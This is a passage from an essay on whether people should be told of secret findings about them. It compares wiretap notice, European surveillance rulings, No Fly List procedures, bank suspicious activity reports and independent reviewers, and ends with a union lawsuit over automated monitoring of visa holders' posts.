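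The notice rules are weaker for national security. When the American government taps someone's phone to gather foreign intelligence, it generally has to tell them only if it intends to use the results against them in a legal proceeding.

The European Court of Human Rights has also accepted that some people will never learn that they were monitored. In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), a group of German lawyers argued that the state should always notify people once it stopped monitoring them. The court disagreed, because a threat can outlast the surveillance by decades and a notice could reveal how the intelligence services work. But it relied on Germany's safeguards, which required the authorities to notify people once this would no longer endanger the purpose of the surveillance and allowed an independent commission to order a minister to do so.

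Russia had no rule requiring that people be told their phones had been tapped, and it lost *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* in 2015. People there usually found out only if prosecutors used the tap against them or somebody leaked it. The European Court of Human Rights said that a country can make up for a lack of notice by letting anyone who suspects surveillance complain to a court without first proving it. Britain has a tribunal that works this way. This helps a journalist who hears odd clicks on the line, but most people under surveillance probably suspect nothing.

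### What people on the No Fly List now learn

The No Fly List bars people from flights to, from or within the United States because the government thinks they might commit terrorism. The list is based on predictions, so many people on it may never have committed a crime. Before 2015, a traveller who was denied boarding could file a complaint, but the government would not say whether she was on the list.

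Thirteen American citizens and permanent residents challenged the procedure for contesting placement on the No Fly List in *Latif v. Holder*. In June 2014 Anna Brown, a federal judge in Oregon, ruled that the procedure violated their right to due process, because people cannot correct a mistake if the government doesn't tell them what it believes. That October, after four years in court, seven of the thirteen learned from the government that they were not on the list.

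Under the procedure the government adopted in 2015, a citizen or permanent resident who has been refused boarding can apply to find out whether she is on the list. If she is, she can ask which criterion she meets and request an unclassified summary of the reasons. She can reply in writing before the head of the Transportation Security Administration makes a final decision, and she can challenge that decision in a federal appeals court. Foreign visitors don't have these rights.

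The government can still withhold anything it considers too sensitive, and the summary may be short or missing. In 2019 another appeals court upheld the procedure for four of the original plaintiffs, although they had not seen all the reasons and had no hearing where they could question witnesses. Telling people whether they are on the list seems to do little harm, because a terrorist could find out by trying to board. The reasons are more sensitive if they would identify an informant.

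### Reports that a bank can never mention

American banks must report transactions that they suspect involve crime. Federal law forbids a bank that files a suspicious activity report from telling the customer, and officials may not tell the customer either unless their duties require it. Unlike the delay in wiretap notice, this ban has no end date, and it applies even if investigators clear the customer or never read the report. Britain also makes it a crime to tip off a customer in ways that could harm an investigation.

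Secrecy makes sense at first, because a money launderer who learns that the bank has reported him could empty the account the same afternoon. A permanent ban on telling the customer is harder to defend if nobody has opened an investigation after ten years. The ban protects bank employees from angry customers and stops criminals from learning which transactions attract attention. But the customer may have lost her account without an explanation, and no court decides whether the secrecy is still necessary in her case.

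The ban covers the report, not the facts behind it, so a bank can still ask questions. Suppose a woman deposits $9,500 in cash twice in one week. Software flags her because criminals often keep cash deposits below the $10,000 reporting threshold. If the bank asks where the money came from, she can show that she sold a car and a boat, clearing herself without learning that she was flagged. Banks generally have 30 days to file a report after noticing something suspicious, so they often have time to ask.

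A court can sometimes examine the suspicion later. Jayesh Shah sued HSBC in London for more than $300 million after the bank delayed his transfers and wouldn't explain why. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2010 that the bank might have to prove it had been suspicious, not simply assert it. HSBC proved it at trial and won in 2012. But the trial was about whether the bank's staff had genuinely suspected Shah, which they could have done even if he was innocent.

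These rules give quite different people control over the secrecy:

| | Who decides on secrecy | How long it lasts | Who checks the finding meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| American criminal wiretap | A judge | Usually up to 90 days after the tap ends | The judge, before approving or extending the tap |
| Surveillance under the European rulings | National authorities, with independent supervision | Until notice would no longer endanger its purpose, which may be never | A court or other independent body |
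| No Fly List, for citizens and permanent residents | Security agencies | Until the person can't board and applies, though some reasons may stay secret | The agencies, then a court if the person sues |
| American suspicious activity report | Congress, for every case | No end date | Bank staff, then investigators if they follow it up |

The wiretap rule is the most convincing of these, because someone outside the investigation has to approve the secrecy and it normally ends. The bank rule is the closest to how many organisations would like to treat AI findings, but the risk that a warned customer will empty the account doesn't apply to a rejected job applicant.

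### Can an independent reviewer replace disclosure?

If a person can't see the finding about her, a reviewer could check it for her, and reviewers are especially good at catching mistakes inside the file. In January 2005, police handcuffed and detained Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, when she tried to board a flight in San Francisco. She sued, and nine years later a judge found that an FBI agent had misread a form and put her on the No Fly List by ticking the wrong boxes. She could not have guessed this, and proving she was harmless would not have revealed it. A reviewer who had the form and could question the agent might have found the mistake in an afternoon.

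A reviewer can also measure how often a system's flags are wrong. Suppose the reviewer investigates 200 randomly chosen flags and finds that only 30 are correct. Then probably between 10% and 20% of all the system's flags are correct, which might be reason enough to stop using the system.

But a reviewer who reads only the file will miss facts that were never in it, as with the lock-up garages in the SyRI example. She therefore needs the power to make enquiries. The bank example shows that she can sometimes question the person without revealing the suspicion. Judges who approve wiretaps normally hear only from the investigators, so it would also help to appoint a lawyer to argue the absent person's side.

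Even then, the person may learn very little. If European police refuse to show someone the data they hold about them, that person can ask the data protection regulator to check it, but the regulator may reply only that it has carried out the necessary checks. A Belgian man received such a reply after he was refused security clearance for a job because he had taken part in demonstrations. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people must be able to challenge such a reply in court, where a judge can examine the reasons for the secrecy.

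Review works best as a temporary substitute for telling the person. A reviewer could approve secrecy for a fixed period, check the finding during that time, and require the agency to ask again if it wants longer. If the agency can't give a reason for secrecy, it should tell the person what it found.

### Software that reads visa holders' posts

Three labour unions sued the US State Department and the Department of Homeland Security in October 2025. The United Auto Workers' *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government uses AI and other automated tools to monitor what visa holders and permanent residents, particularly those at universities, post online, and punishes people for views it dislikes. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the unions also object that people reapplying for visas must make their social media profiles public.

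The lawsuit is mainly about free speech. The unions want the court to stop the programme, which would go further than making the government tell people what its software found. But the lack of individual notice affects how people behave. Officials have announced that they are looking for people who hate America, but they have not told each visa holder whether anything has been flagged. The unions say in their complaint that members have deleted accounts, given up leadership roles and avoided union elections, and that some citizens have stopped speaking out to protect foreign relatives. If that is right, many people whom the software never flagged are behaving as if they had been flagged.

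Visa holders also have few ways to challenge a finding. The State Department can revoke a visa at any time, and the law allows a court to review the revocation only in a deportation case where it is the sole ground for deportation. Under the department's rules, consular officers should tell the holder about a revocation if practicable. Even a holder who is told may never learn which post led to the decision or how the software interpreted that post.

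Secrecy can make it hard to sue. In 2013 the US Supreme Court threw out a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and others who brought it could not show that the government was intercepting their calls or was certain to do so. The unions instead point to harm they can document, such as members withdrawing from union activities. The government disputed the court's jurisdiction in its *Notice of Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York, 2026).

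Judge Alvin Hellerstein rejected that motion on October 1, 2026, according to EFF (2026), a digital rights group that represents the unions. The case can go ahead, but the judge has not decided whether the programme exists as the unions describe it or whether it is legal. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal* (2026) reports that in March a judge in Boston let a separate challenge to the mass revocation of student visas proceed and held that courts could review the government's actions.

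The usual reasons for secrecy are weak when the evidence is a public post. The government can save a copy before it contacts the author, and she already knows what she wrote. Unless she is under investigation for something more serious, officials could show her the post and the software's interpretation before they revoke her visa. She might be able to show that it was a joke, that she was quoting someone she disagreed with, or that the account belongs to someone else with the same name.
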